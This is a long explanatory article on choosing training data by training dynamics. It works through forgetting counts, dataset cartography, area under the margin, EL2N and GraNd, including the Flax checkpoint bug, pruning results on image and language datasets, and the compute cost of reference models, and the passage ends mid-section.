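# Choosing training examples by how a model learns them: loss trajectories, dataset cartography, learnability scores and the cost of reference models

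## What does a training run reveal about a single example?

Training dynamics are statistics of how a model behaves on each training example while it trains. Researchers use them to choose data. They record the model's error on every example at several points in a run, turn those errors into a score, and use the score to decide which examples to keep, repeat or drop. The best-known such method is dataset cartography, which Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Dataset Cartography* to diagnose language datasets. Related methods compare the model's error on an example with a second model's error.

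Interest in this question is mostly practical, because training takes most of the computation. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that over 90% of the computation for its family of open language models went to the base model, the version that exists before any tuning for conversation. If part of the data contributes nothing or does harm, a method that found that part with little computation would save a lot, but keeping the computation low is difficult.

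### Loss, updates and epochs

A neural network turns an input into an output by way of a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. In a classifier the output is a probability for each possible answer: given a product review, say, 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative". A language model does the same for the next fragment of text. The dataset supplies the answer that ought to come out, the label, and the loss is the number that training reduces in order to get there. For one example it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer:

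loss = −log p(correct answer)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 for the correct answer gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.05 gives 3.0. "Correct" here means only that the dataset lists the answer as correct, so the formula treats a wrong label the same way as a right one, which causes many problems.

Training lowers the loss in small steps. The computer draws a batch of examples, often a few dozen, and runs the model on them to get the losses; this is the forward pass. It then works backward through the network to find the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and moves every parameter a little way downhill:

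new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

A model trains through a series of gradient updates, and a full pass over the dataset is an epoch. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved during training. Researchers can use it later to compute the loss on any example at that point.

A low loss on training examples proves little by itself, since a large network can memorise them, even those with wrong labels. Practitioners therefore measure the model on held-out data, which are examples kept out of training. But held-out data sometimes overlaps with the training set. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited a collection of 400,000 scanned documents that researchers have used since 2015 as the standard test of document classifiers. They found that 35.2% of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, so a high test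 score partly reflects memorisation.

### Redundant, mislabelled and irrelevant examples

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) argued in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* that most of the computation in web-scale training goes to examples that the model has already learnt or cannot learn.

Redundancy is easiest to see in web text. The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters for spam, length, language and the like cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies then cut 67% of what remained, and two further passes, for near-copies and repeated boilerplate, left 9.7 billion. Finding copies takes no trained model, but an example can be redundant without being a copy. Mindermann and colleagues call a point redundant once the model has learnt it and its loss can't fall any further. The text alone doesn't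 show this, because it depends on the model and the stage of training.

Wrong labels are common even in famous datasets. Larson and Leach estimate that about 10.5% of the labels in their document collection are wrong, from 1.5% among résumés to 31.3% among letters. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the most widely used benchmark in image recognition, and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. They checked only the validation images, so the rate in the much larger training set could differ. They also found that many images have no single correct label, since 33.3% fit more than one and 3.8% show nothing from any of the thousand classes. The label of such an image is often just the search query that retrieved it.

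Irrelevance is the hardest of these defects to define, because an example is irrelevant only relative to a chosen test. Mindermann and colleagues use the term for inputs so unusual that they will seldom appear when the model is used, so learning them does little for its measured performance. They also warn that a method that drops such points may drop data about minority groups, which have little weight in the held-out loss.

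### Three histories

The table shows three invented training examples for a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative. It gives the probability the model assigns to the correct label after each of five epochs, with the loss in brackets.

| Example | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 (0.11) | 0.95 (0.05) | 0.95 (0.05) | 0.98 (0.02) | 0.97 (0.03) |
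| B | 0.20 (1.61) | 0.70 (0.36) | 0.30 (1.20) | 0.80 (0.22) | 0.60 (0.51) |
| C | 0.05 (3.00) | 0.10 (2.30) | 0.05 (3.00) | 0.10 (2.30) | 0.20 (1.61) |

The losses along a row are the example's loss trajectory.

A was easy. The model learned it in one pass and didn't forget it. Further updates on A change almost nothing, because in an ordinary classifier an update pushes up the score of the labelled answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. After epoch 5, 1 − p is 0.03 for A and 0.80 for C, so the push on C is about 27 times as strong.

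The model sometimes gets B right, then gets it wrong again after updates on other examples. Perhaps the review is half praise and half complaint, or depends on a turn of phrase that the model has only partly learned. The model can still learn something from more training on B.

C has two possible labels, and at every epoch the model puts between 80% and 95% of its probability on the one C was not given. Either the review is difficult or its label is wrong. The probability of the given label rises to 0.20 at the end, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, since the rise could be late learning or the start of memorisation.

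In dataset cartography, A is easy-to-learn, B is ambiguous and C is hard-to-learn. These terms describe one model's record on each example, and another model's record might differ.

Real training histories roughly follow this pattern. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked whether a medical image classifier's top prediction matched the label at each stage of training. The predictions mostly matched throughout for easy images, went back and forth for hard but correctly labelled images, and mostly disagreed throughout for mislabelled images.

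### Why one reading is not enough

B after epoch 1 and C after epoch 5 have the same probability, 0.20, and so the same loss, 1.61. A program that uses only the loss can't distinguish them, even though B reaches 0.70 one epoch later and C may never get there. A high loss means the model gives the label a low probability, but it doesn't show whether the model or the label is wrong.

Other single measurements have the same weakness. Li and colleagues tracked entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. Early in training, entropy was about the same for correctly and wrongly labelled images. Later the two groups separated on average, but one hard, correctly labelled picture of a mole followed nearly the same entropy curve as a picture of a mole wrongly labelled "melanoma".

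Selecting examples by a single loss reading can greatly reduce accuracy when some labels are wrong. Mindermann and colleagues trained a mid-sized image network on half of the CIFAR-10 training set (small photographs in ten classes), and at each step kept only the tenth of a larger batch with the highest current loss. With clean labels, this ended at 90% test accuracy, compared with 87% for training in random order. When they switched 10% of the labels at random, selection by loss ended at 28%, while random order still reached 85%. The mislabeled examples had the highest losses, so the rule kept selecting them.

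An example's loss over the whole training run is better than its final loss at revealing a wrong label, at least when researchers planted the error. In *Loss Knows Best*, Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026) used Cholec80, a set of videos of gall-bladder operations in which every frame is labelled with the phase of surgery. They trained a model on some of the videos, saving a checkpoint after each of 200 epochs, then computed the loss of every frame in other videos, where they had inserted wrong labels. The average loss over all checkpoints ranked a mislabelled frame above a correct one 92.0% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the final checkpoint alone, which is still well above chance. When the planted error was a swap in the order of two phases, the average scored 78.5% and the final checkpoint 44.6%, which is worse than chance. Natural mistakes are probably harder to find than planted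 ones, so these percentages should not be taken as a forecast for an ordinary dataset.

Even a long record of high loss does not prove that a label is wrong, as Alwis and colleagues stress. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, a 2022 paper on why some examples are hard to learn, distinguishes mislabelled examples from rare ones, which have few similar examples in the dataset, and from complex ones, which need a more powerful model or more data. C could be any of these. Sometimes a person has to look at the example to decide. The appendix to *RREDCoT* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, describes such a check on a set of mathematics questions. Some questions looked trivial but were tagged "Hard" and had no worked solution. Almost all of these had wrong answers on file, which may be why the model had struggled to learn them.

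### Choosing once, or at every step

A score can be used in two ways. Offline pruning chooses a fixed subset of the data before training starts and discards the rest. Online batch selection draws a large candidate batch at each step, scores it, and trains only on the highest-scoring examples. Some authors call these static and dynamic pruning, as in *OPERA* (2026), a paper on training search models.

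An online method skips example A while its loss is low, but can pick it up again if the model forgets it and its loss rises. An offline method trains on a fixed subset and never revisits the discarded data, a contrast that *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) also draws. A is redundant for a model that has already learnt it, but the model trained on the pruned set starts from scratch, so it must learn from other examples in the subset whatever it would have learnt from A.

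Online selection relies on recorded losses, which go out of date as the model trains. In *Online Batch Selection for Faster Training of Neural Networks*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2015) tested an early version of the idea. They ranked all 50,000 training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by their most recent loss and drew the high-ranked images more often. Two standard training algorithms, Adam and AdaDelta, then ran about five times faster, counted in epochs, than on shuffled data. Using the losses that training computes anyway added roughly 5% to running time, but the fivefold gain lasted only for the first ten epochs. To keep it, they had to recompute every loss once every two epochs, at an expected overhead of about 20%. MNIST was also an easy test for the method because it has few wrong labels, so a high loss mostly meant that the model had not yet learnt the image.

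Both approaches get harder at the scale of language models. A five-epoch history requires training on each example five times, but Mindermann and colleagues observe that training on web-scale data often reaches its best performance in less than half an epoch, so the model sees each example at most once. Getting a loss trajectory for an example then requires running a series of saved checkpoints on it, with an extra forward pass for each checkpoint.

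### The reference model and its price

The learner is the model one wants to train, and a reference model is any other model trained to score examples for it. Loshchilov and Hutter needed no reference model because they used the learner's own losses as scores. Dataset cartography plots each example on a data map by the average and spread of its correct-label probabilities over the epochs. Swayamdipta and colleagues acknowledge that drawing the map requires first training a model on the full dataset, so the reference model is a complete earlier run. A learnability score is the learner's current loss on an example minus a reference model's loss on the same example. Mindermann and colleagues use a small reference model trained on held-out data.

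Whether the reference model comes from a full earlier run or is a small companion model, someone has to train it and then run it over the data. This extra computation is a familiar complaint in the field. *Partial Forward Blocking* (2025), which proposes a way of skipping examples during training that takes less computation, lists extra surrogate models and heavy gradient computations as the reasons why many online methods save so little.

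The evidence on all these methods bears on two questions. The first is whether the scores pick better data, so that the learner ends up more accurate, or reaches the same accuracy in fewer updates, than with data drawn at random. The second is whether using the scores saves more computation than producing them takes. A method can pick better data and still use more computation overall. If a data map takes one full run, and the learner then trains on the best third of the data for the same number of epochs, the total is one and a third runs, where ordinary training takes one. The method saves computation only if the reference model takes much less computation to train than the learner, or if many later runs share the same map.

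## How is a loss history turned into a score?

To sort examples, a program has to reduce each one's row of five probabilities to one number, or perhaps two, and every way of doing this discards part of the history. Some scores use only whether the model was right at each epoch. Others average the probabilities, or use only the error at one early epoch. Examples A, B and C from the table above (the review the model learnt at once, the one it repeatedly learnt and forgot, and the one it never learnt) are enough to show how the main scores work and where they differ.

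### Counting how often the model forgets

The simplest record is a list of right and wrong answers. With two possible labels, the model is right whenever it gives the correct label a probability above 0.5. So A has five right answers, C has five wrong ones, and B goes wrong, right, wrong, right, right.

*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) defines a forgetting event as a change from right to wrong between one reading and the next. B has one, at epoch 3. A has none, so it counts as unforgettable. C also has none, but only because the model never learnt it. The paper ranks never-learnt examples as if the model had forgotten them infinitely often.

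Counting forgetting events exactly would require a prediction on every example after every update, which would take far more computation than the training itself. Toneva and colleagues check an example only when it comes up in a batch, because training already computes its prediction then. This misses some events, so the count is a lower bound. Counting this way adds almost no computation to a training run, but it still requires the run.

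Their main experiment used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They trained the network for 200 epochs, sorted the images by count, removed the least forgotten and trained a new network from scratch on the rest. With 30% of the images removed, accuracy was about the same as with the full set, and with 35% removed it dropped by less than 0.2 points. When they removed images at random instead, accuracy fell quickly. On easier datasets they could remove more with little loss of accuracy, up to 80% of MNIST and 50% of a version of MNIST with the pixels scrambled in one fixed pattern.

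Images with high counts are therefore mostly worth keeping. But when Toneva and colleagues deleted blocks of 5,000 images, starting with the least forgotten, the damage grew from block to block and then shrank at the end, which suggests that some of the most forgotten images do harm. When they gave 20% of the images random labels, the mislabelled images were the most forgotten, and none of them was unforgettable.

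The count is fairly repeatable. Counts from two runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data, had a correlation of 0.89. A full run isn't strictly necessary, because the ranking was already reasonable after 25 of the 200 epochs and had settled after 75.

### Confidence, variability and correctness

A forgetting count treats a probability of 0.51 the same as 0.99. Swayamdipta and colleagues keep the probabilities. If p₁ to p_E are the probabilities of the correct label at the end of each of E epochs, then:

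confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E

variability = √( [(p₁ − confidence)² + … + (p_E − confidence)²] / E )

correctness = (number of epochs in which the model's top answer is the label) / E

For B, the probabilities add up to 2.60, so its confidence is 0.52. The squared distances from 0.52 add up to 0.268. Dividing by 5 and taking the square root gives a variability of 0.23. Some software divides by E − 1 by default, which would give 0.26, so it is worth checking the divisor before comparing two maps. A has confidence 0.95 and variability 0.03, and C has 0.10 and 0.05. Correctness is 5/5 for A, 3/5 for B and 0/5 for C. This measure is coarse because five epochs allow only six values.

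Swayamdipta and colleagues computed these numbers over five or six epochs of training RoBERTa-large, a language model already trained on a large body of general text. Variability measured after stopping a run early correlated highly with variability from a complete run. They treat low confidence as a sign of a possible labelling error and high variability as a reason to keep an example, and they tested both interpretations in experiments with data maps.

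### Averaging the margin

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, wanted to find wrong labels, and they work one step further back in the network. Before a classifier produces probabilities it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The margin at one epoch is the logit of the assigned label minus the largest of the other logits, and the area under the margin (AUM) is the average margin over the epochs:

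AUM = average over epochs of (logit of the label − largest other logit)

With two classes, the margin equals log(p / (1 − p)), so we can compute it from the table. A's margin at epoch 1 is log(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20, and its average over the five epochs is 3.09. B's average is 0.08 and C's is −2.33.

Pleiss and colleagues give the example of a picture of a bird labelled "dog". Each update on that picture pushes the network towards "dog", while updates on correctly labelled birds push it towards "bird". For most of the run the "dog" logit stays well below the "bird" logit, so the margin is negative. Averaging the margin over epochs helps because its value at any one epoch is noisy. In their plot of one clean and one mislabelled image, the two margins crossed several times during training, while the running averages separated after a few epochs.

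A low AUM therefore means "suspect an error", but how low? Zero is a bad cutoff. On a copy of CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) with 40% wrong labels, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM. So Pleiss and colleagues plant errors of their own:

1. They take a random sample of training images, about as many as an average class contains, and move them to an extra class that doesn't really exist. The network can learn these labels only by memorising them.
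2. They train until the first drop in the learning rate, roughly halfway through an ordinary run, before the network has memorised much.
3. They find the AUM that 99% of the planted errors fall below, and flag every real example at or under it.
4. They repeat the procedure with a different sample, to judge the images that sat in the fake class the first time.

Two half-length runs take about as much compute as one ordinary run. On about 100,000 web images in 50 classes, labelled only by the search query that found them, the procedure flagged 17.8% of the data, and training on the remainder cut the test error from 21.4% to 19.8%. On the ordinary CIFAR-100, which people had labelled, it flagged 13.0% and cut the error from 33.0% to 31.8%. On the full ImageNet, it flagged 2.7%, and removing those images did not reduce the error, which went from 24.2% to 24.4%.

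The accuracy gains from cleaning are much smaller when labelling errors are systematic. Suppose annotators label 40% of all birds "dog" and never use any other wrong label. The network then learns to answer "bird" with about 60% confidence and "dog" with about 40%, so a mislabelled bird has a margin only slightly below zero. That is well above the margins of the planted errors, so the method doesn't flag it. In a test of this kind on CIFAR-10, removing the flagged images gave an error of 41.3%, compared with 43.7% for training on everything and 10.8% for training on only the correctly labelled images.

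### Scoring after a few epochs

All of these scores need at least a good part of a training run. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, looked for scores that work much earlier. They start from the gradient. If one example drops out of a batch, the loss on any other example changes at a slightly different rate, and they prove that the difference is at most a constant times the length of the missing example's gradient. The constant is the same whichever example drops out, so gradient length can serve as a ranking. An example with a short gradient can't matter much at that step. One with a long gradient may or may not matter, because long gradients can cancel each other out. Hence the gradient norm score, GraNd:

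GraNd = average over training runs of the length of the example's gradient

The invented table can't supply this number, because it depends on the network's parameters. But the gradient is a sum with one term per class, and each term is the error on that class multiplied by the gradient of that class's logit. If the logit gradients are about equally long for every example and roughly at right angles to each other, only the errors make a difference between examples. That leaves a simpler score, the error norm, EL2N:

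EL2N = average over training runs of √( sum over classes of (probability − target)² )

Here the target is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. With two classes the square root equals √2 × (1 − p), so after epoch 1 the scores are 0.14 for A, 1.13 for B and 1.34 for C. B's score falls to 0.42 at epoch 2 and rises to 0.99 at epoch 3. For an example like B, a single score from one run is largely a matter of chance, and Paul and colleagues found that averaging over about ten runs with different random starts was essential.

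Removing the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10, using scores from epoch 20 of 200, did not reduce accuracy. For CIFAR-100, the paper says in one place that removing 25% of the examples did not reduce accuracy, and in another that it reduced accuracy by 1%. Random subsets of the same size did worse. Three versions of the scores ignored the labels, and none was much better than removing half of CIFAR-10 at random, so most of the information in the scores seems to come from the labels.

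Scoring the examples early in training took ten runs of 20 epochs, which add up to 200 epochs, the length of one complete run. Paul and colleagues also kept the number of updates fixed when they trained on the smaller sets, so a network with half the images saw each one twice as often. The experiment showed that half the images were enough, but it saved no training computation. They point out one case where the scores need almost no extra computation. People usually try several learning rates and similar settings before a serious run, and scores averaged over the nine trial runs of such a search worked as well as scores from nine runs with the best settings.

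Selection by EL2N keeps the examples with high scores, again except for some at the very top. When Paul and colleagues kept 40% of CIFAR-10, the best subset left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images. After they scrambled 10% of the labels, the best subset left out more of them.

### The bug behind GraNd at initialization

Kirsch (2023) showed in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?* that GraNd does not work at initialization, before the network has trained at all. The 2021 version of *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* had claimed that it did, which would have made it possible to prune a dataset without training anything.

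Kirsch suspected that GraNd at initialization, the score computed on an untrained network, might merely track the length of the input, treated as a vector of pixel values. The algebra for a one-layer classifier supports this. In that case the gradient's length is exactly the length of the error vector times the length of the input, and before training the errors are about the same for every image, so the score varies mainly with input length. Kirsch then measured a strong correlation between the two on CIFAR-10 in three different code bases. Pruning by either measure was no better than removing examples at random, and in one of his two pruning experiments GraNd at initialization did worse.

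The cause was a bug in Flax, the software library that Paul and colleagues had used. Its function for loading checkpoints took a training step number but treated step 0 as if no number had been given, so it loaded the latest checkpoint instead. The supposedly untrained networks had therefore been trained. Flax's developers had fixed the bug in April 2021, but Paul and colleagues hadn't rerun their experiments. They have since corrected the paper and withdrawn the claim. Kirsch did reproduce the EL2N result at epoch 20, and found that GraNd at epoch 20 performs about as well.

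### Same ranking, opposite advice

| Score | A | B | C | Training needed | High value means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting events | 0 | 1 | infinite | one run, or the first 75 of 200 epochs | keep, but the very top may be errors |
| Correctness | 5/5 | 3/5 | 0/5 | one run | easy (low: suspect an error) |
| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.10 | one run | easy (low: suspect an error) |
| Variability | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.05 | one run | keep |
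| AUM | 3.09 | 0.08 | −2.33 | two half runs | label probably right (low: suspect an error) |
| EL2N, epoch 1 | 0.14 | 1.13 | 1.34 | ten runs of 20 epochs in 200 | keep, but the very top may be errors |
| GraNd | – | – | – | as for EL2N | keep |

All of these scores use the label. Only variability ranks B highest. The others, except GraNd, put A at one end and C at the other, but people use that order in opposite ways: pruning by forgetting or EL2N keeps C first, while cleaning by AUM removes it first.

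Keeping the hardest examples works as long as only a small part of the dataset is removed. *UNSEEN* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared removing examples by score with removing them at random, training a new network on each reduced set. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. Training on the full datasets gave 95.50 for CIFAR-10, 79.24 for CIFAR-100 and 73.61 for ImageNet.

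| Dataset, share removed | Random | Forgetting | AUM | EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 30% | 94.67 | 95.48 | 95.49 | 95.36 |
| CIFAR-10, 70% | 91.04 | 93.22 | 92.44 | 91.10 |
| CIFAR-100, 30% | 76.00 | 78.16 | 77.98 | 77.44 |
| CIFAR-100, 70% | 66.26 | 48.48 | 38.54 | 35.03 |
| ImageNet, 30% | 72.16 | 71.96 | 72.96 | 72.65 |
| ImageNet, 70% | 70.00 | 68.14 | 44.58 | 62.78 |

AUM is used here as a pruning score, which almost certainly means keeping the low-margin examples that Pleiss and colleagues would discard. When 30% of the data is removed, the scores mostly beat random removal by a point or two of accuracy. When 70% is removed on CIFAR-100, they do far worse than random removal.

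Paul and colleagues had seen the same sharp drop and guessed that keeping only the hardest examples leaves out whole groups of ordinary ones that the test contains. *Adaptive Dataset Quantization* (2025) provides some evidence for this. With 87.5% of CIFAR-10 removed, it reports 35.19% accuracy from keeping the examples with the top EL2N scores and 80.15% from random removal. Combining the same scores with CCS, which draws examples from across the range of scores, gave 87.05%. But CCS also discards some of the hardest examples as probable errors, according to Nagaraj, Ravikumar and Roy in *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025), so the improvement could come from better coverage, fewer bad labels or both. The benefit of CCS isn't settled either, because Xu and colleagues found that it did worse than random removal on CIFAR-100 at every removal rate from 30% to 70%.

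Xu and colleagues instead blame scoring images with a model that has already trained on them. Such a model fits nearly all of the images, so their scores bunch together. More than 90% of CIFAR-10 images had an entropy close to zero. The order of images with such similar scores is mostly chance, and on CIFAR-100 the rankings from two runs with different seeds had a correlation of only 0.43. The researchers split the data into four parts, trained a model on each, and scored every image with the models that had not trained on it, which raised the correlation to 0.92. Their full method, which adds a second round of selection, reached 68.49% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 70% of the images removed, about two points better than random selection. On ImageNet, with the same share removed, it was only 0.26 points better.

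### Keeping the whole curve

Any single-number score gives some different histories the same value. A fourth review, D, has probabilities 0.10, 0.10, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.90. Its confidence is 0.52 and its correctness is 3/5, the same as B's, but the model retained D after learning it and forgot B. Variability doesn't capture this difference because it ignores the order of the epochs. D's variability is 0.36, so a data map would place D further into the ambiguous region than B.

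The alternative is to compare whole loss trajectories. *CTRL* (Yue and Jha, 2022) trains a network on the possibly mislabelled data, records every example's loss at every epoch and smooths the curves. Within each class, it then runs K-means, a standard algorithm that sorts items into a chosen number of groups by similarity, and treats the groups with the highest losses as mislabelled. For more stable results, it can split the run into several stretches of epochs, cluster each one separately and combine the results by vote. The clustering sets the cutoff between clean and mislabelled examples, whereas a plain ranking needs someone to choose it. With about 20% of labels wrong, removing the flagged examples and retraining could raise accuracy, averaged over classes, by more than 10%. Using the losses from only one epoch in eight worked nearly as well. *SmallToLarge (S2L)* (2024) also clusters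 loss trajectories, but records them on a small model to choose data for a larger one.

Nagaraj and colleagues use a reference curve instead of groups. For each class, they average the loss on held-out images at every epoch, then correlate the epoch-to-epoch changes in a training example's loss with the changes in that average. They keep examples with a high correlation, since a low or negative one usually marks an atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled example. This favours examples that behave like the test data, whereas forgetting counts and EL2N favour difficult ones. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, even where the chosen subsets didn't perform best, they stayed within 1% of those from methods that need more compute. The method still requires a training run on the full dataset and the loss of every held-out image at every checkpoint.

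## What did dataset cartography find about easy, ambiguous and hard examples?

Dataset cartography records only an example's confidence and variability instead of its whole loss curve. Swayamdipta and colleagues used RoBERTa-large to draw a data map for each of four language datasets, with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical. They then trained new models on examples from different parts of the maps to find out which ones a model needs.

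### The four maps

Each dataset consists of questions with a fixed set of answers:

- WinoGrande has 40,399 training sentences, each with a gap and two candidates to fill it. If a man bought the roses and not the carnations because the ___ were more beautiful, the answer is "roses".
- SNLI has 549,368 pairs of sentences. The model decides whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or leaves it open, a task known as natural language inference.
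- MultiNLI has 392,703 pairs in the same format, from more varied sources.
- QNLI has 104,744 pairs of a question and a sentence. The model decides whether the sentence contains the answer.

On all four maps, most points are in the top-left corner, where confidence is high and variability is low. These are the easy-to-learn examples. A smaller group, the hard-to-learn examples, is at the bottom left. The ambiguous examples form a bulge on the right, about halfway up.

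The bulge is partly a result of arithmetic. If the probabilities for an example have mean m, their standard deviation can't exceed √(m(1 − m)). That limit is 0.5 when m is 0.5, about 0.22 when m is 0.05 or 0.95, and zero when m is 0 or 1. So an example can only lie far to the right if its confidence is middling. An example with middling confidence can still lie on the left, because a model that gives the label a probability of 0.5 at every epoch produces a point halfway up the left edge.

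The regions have no natural borders. For their experiments Swayamdipta and colleagues ranked the examples by one measure at a time: "ambiguous" meant the highest variability, "hard-to-learn" the lowest confidence. Poesina, Caragea and Ionescu (2024), in *A Novel Cartography-Based Curriculum Learning Method Applied on RoNLI*, noticed a side effect when they mapped a Romanian inference dataset this way. Some examples landed in two groups and others in none. They proposed a single difficulty score instead:

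difficulty = 1 − confidence + variability, if confidence is above 0.5

difficulty = 3 − confidence − variability, otherwise

For the three invented reviews this gives 0.08 for A, 0.71 for B and 2.85 for C, which is the order easy, ambiguous, hard.

### Training on a third of the data

The selection test used in-distribution test sets, which come from the same collection as the training data, and out-of-distribution test sets, which come from elsewhere. Some out-of-distribution sets are designed to make models trained on the original collection fail.

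The two can differ widely for the same model because datasets contain shortcuts. In MultiNLI, pairs whose second sentence contains a word like "not" are often labeled "contradiction", and pairs whose sentences share many words are often labeled "entailment". Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, trained a standard language model, BERT-base, on MultiNLI. Its accuracy was 84.5% on held-out MultiNLI pairs. On HANS, a set of pairs with heavy word overlap, its accuracy was 98.1% when the first sentence entailed the second and 26.7% when it didn't.

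For out-of-distribution tests, Swayamdipta and colleagues used:

- for WinoGrande, 424 questions from the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older collection of similar puzzles;
- for SNLI and MultiNLI, the 1,105 handcrafted pairs of NLI Diagnostics;
- for QNLI, 5,324 items from Adversarial SQuAD, whose makers added distracting sentences to the documents.

The procedure was to train on the full dataset, rank the examples, keep 33% of them, retune the learning rate and train a new RoBERTa-large on only those examples. The WinoGrande results below are percent accuracies averaged over three random seeds.

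| Training data | WinoGrande (in-distribution) | Winograd Schema Challenge (out-of-distribution) |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Highest confidence (easy-to-learn) | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| Most forgotten | 75.5 | 84.8 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 75.7 | 85.7 |
| AFLite | 76.8 | 86.6 |
| Lowest confidence (hard-to-learn) | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| Highest variability (ambiguous) | 78.7 | 87.6 |

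Three of the rows are earlier methods. "Most forgotten" uses the forgetting count of Toneva and colleagues. Uncertainty sampling trains a model on 1% of the data and picks the examples it is least sure about. AFLite throws out examples that simple linear classifiers can predict. (The out-of-distribution scores are the higher ones here, which looks odd. Swayamdipta and colleagues explain it by the official WinoGrande test questions, which had been through AFLite and so lost their easy cases.)

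The ambiguous third beat the random third by 5.4 points in-distribution and came within a point of the full dataset. The easy third did worse than random, so the difficult examples clearly taught the model more on this dataset. The out-of-distribution gain is less certain. The ambiguous third beat the full dataset by 1.6 points, or about seven more correct answers out of 424. It beat the hard-to-learn third by only 0.4 points, or fewer than two questions, and each average had a standard deviation of 0.6 or 0.7 across seeds. These results therefore support choosing difficult examples much more strongly than choosing by variability in particular.

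The other three datasets gave a similar ranking:

| Training data | SNLI | NLI Diagnostics, after SNLI | MultiNLI | NLI Diagnostics, after MultiNLI | QNLI | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 92.0 | 61.8 | 90.2 | 65.0 | 93.7 | 81.7 |
| Random third | 91.3 | 60.4 | 89.8 | 64.6 | 92.7 | 78.3 |
| Hard-to-learn third | 91.8 | 62.0 | 89.5 | 65.3 | 93.3 | 83.3 |
| Ambiguous third | 92.2 | 63.5 | 90.1 | 66.9 | 93.8 | 83.9 |

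The training sets produce almost the same in-distribution accuracy. Training on a random third of SNLI comes within a point of training on all of it, so careful selection has little room to improve the result. The differences are larger out-of-distribution. The most convincing is on QNLI, where the gain over the full dataset was 2.2 points, or roughly 117 more correct answers on 5,324 items, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6. On NLI Diagnostics the gains are about 20 pairs each, and those columns report the best of three runs instead of the average, so they probably overstate every result a little. The gain for models trained on SNLI was also uneven, with accuracy rising from 54.6% to 58.5% on pairs that depend on word meaning but staying at 67.9% on pairs that depend on who did what to whom.

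Swayamdipta and colleagues suggest that a model can do better on unfamiliar tests with less data because a model with more data tends to fit the quirks of the dataset and not the task. If a shortcut often solves the easy-to-learn examples, then training without them would favor the shortcut less. The experiment by Sanh and colleagues fits this idea. They first trained a tiny model, with 4 million parameters, which relied heavily on word overlap and negation. They then trained BERT-base so that examples the tiny model got right with high confidence contributed little to the updates. Accuracy on the difficult HANS pairs rose from 26.7% to 56.4%, while accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.4%. But that is a different method, and the cartography experiments didn't measure how many easy-to-learn examples a shortcut would solve, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

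### Why a model still needs easy examples

Swayamdipta and colleagues tested whether smaller, more ambiguous training sets would do even better, using the top 50%, 33%, 25%, 17%, 10%, 5% and 1% of WinoGrande examples by variability. Accuracy held up well on both test sets down to 25%. At 17%, or nearly 6,900 examples, the model scored at chance level, and restarting with other random seeds didn't help. Random subsets of the same sizes worked until the size reached 1%, so the shortage of data can't be the whole explanation.

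They then swapped some of the 17% for easy-to-learn examples. Replacing a tenth, fewer than 700 examples, was enough for the model to learn, and its in-distribution accuracy was higher than with a random subset of the same size. Replacing too many lowered the accuracy again. On out-of-distribution data, the mixtures matched the random subset or did worse, so the advantage seen with a third of the data disappeared.

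The paper doesn't establish why training failed, but it notes that such failures are common when large pre-trained models train on small datasets. One possible reason is that examples near the border between two answers produce conflicting updates, which a model that hasn't yet learnt the basic task can't resolve. The pattern resembles the image experiments, where keeping only the hardest examples also failed under heavy pruning. Swayamdipta and colleagues left the best balance of easy and ambiguous examples as an open problem.

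Training can also start with the easy examples, an approach known as curriculum learning. Poesina and colleagues trained a Romanian version of BERT on their examples in order of difficulty. Ordinary training, with extra copies of the rare classes to balance the data, reached 73% accuracy, and ordering by the difficulty score left that unchanged. Accuracy reached 75% when they ordered by the score and also made sure that every stage contained all the classes. The class mix therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the order.

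### What the hard-to-learn region contains

Some hard-to-learn examples are plainly wrong. In one WinoGrande sentence Jason, unlike Joel, got into a deep financial hole because one of them managed his fortune poorly, and the label names Joel. To test whether low confidence finds such errors in general, Swayamdipta and colleagues planted some:

1. They flipped the labels of 1% of the WinoGrande training set, about 400 examples. They took these from the easy-to-learn region, where the original labels were most likely right.
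2. They retrained RoBERTa-large and computed a new map. The flipped examples had moved to lower confidence, and some had moved towards higher variability.
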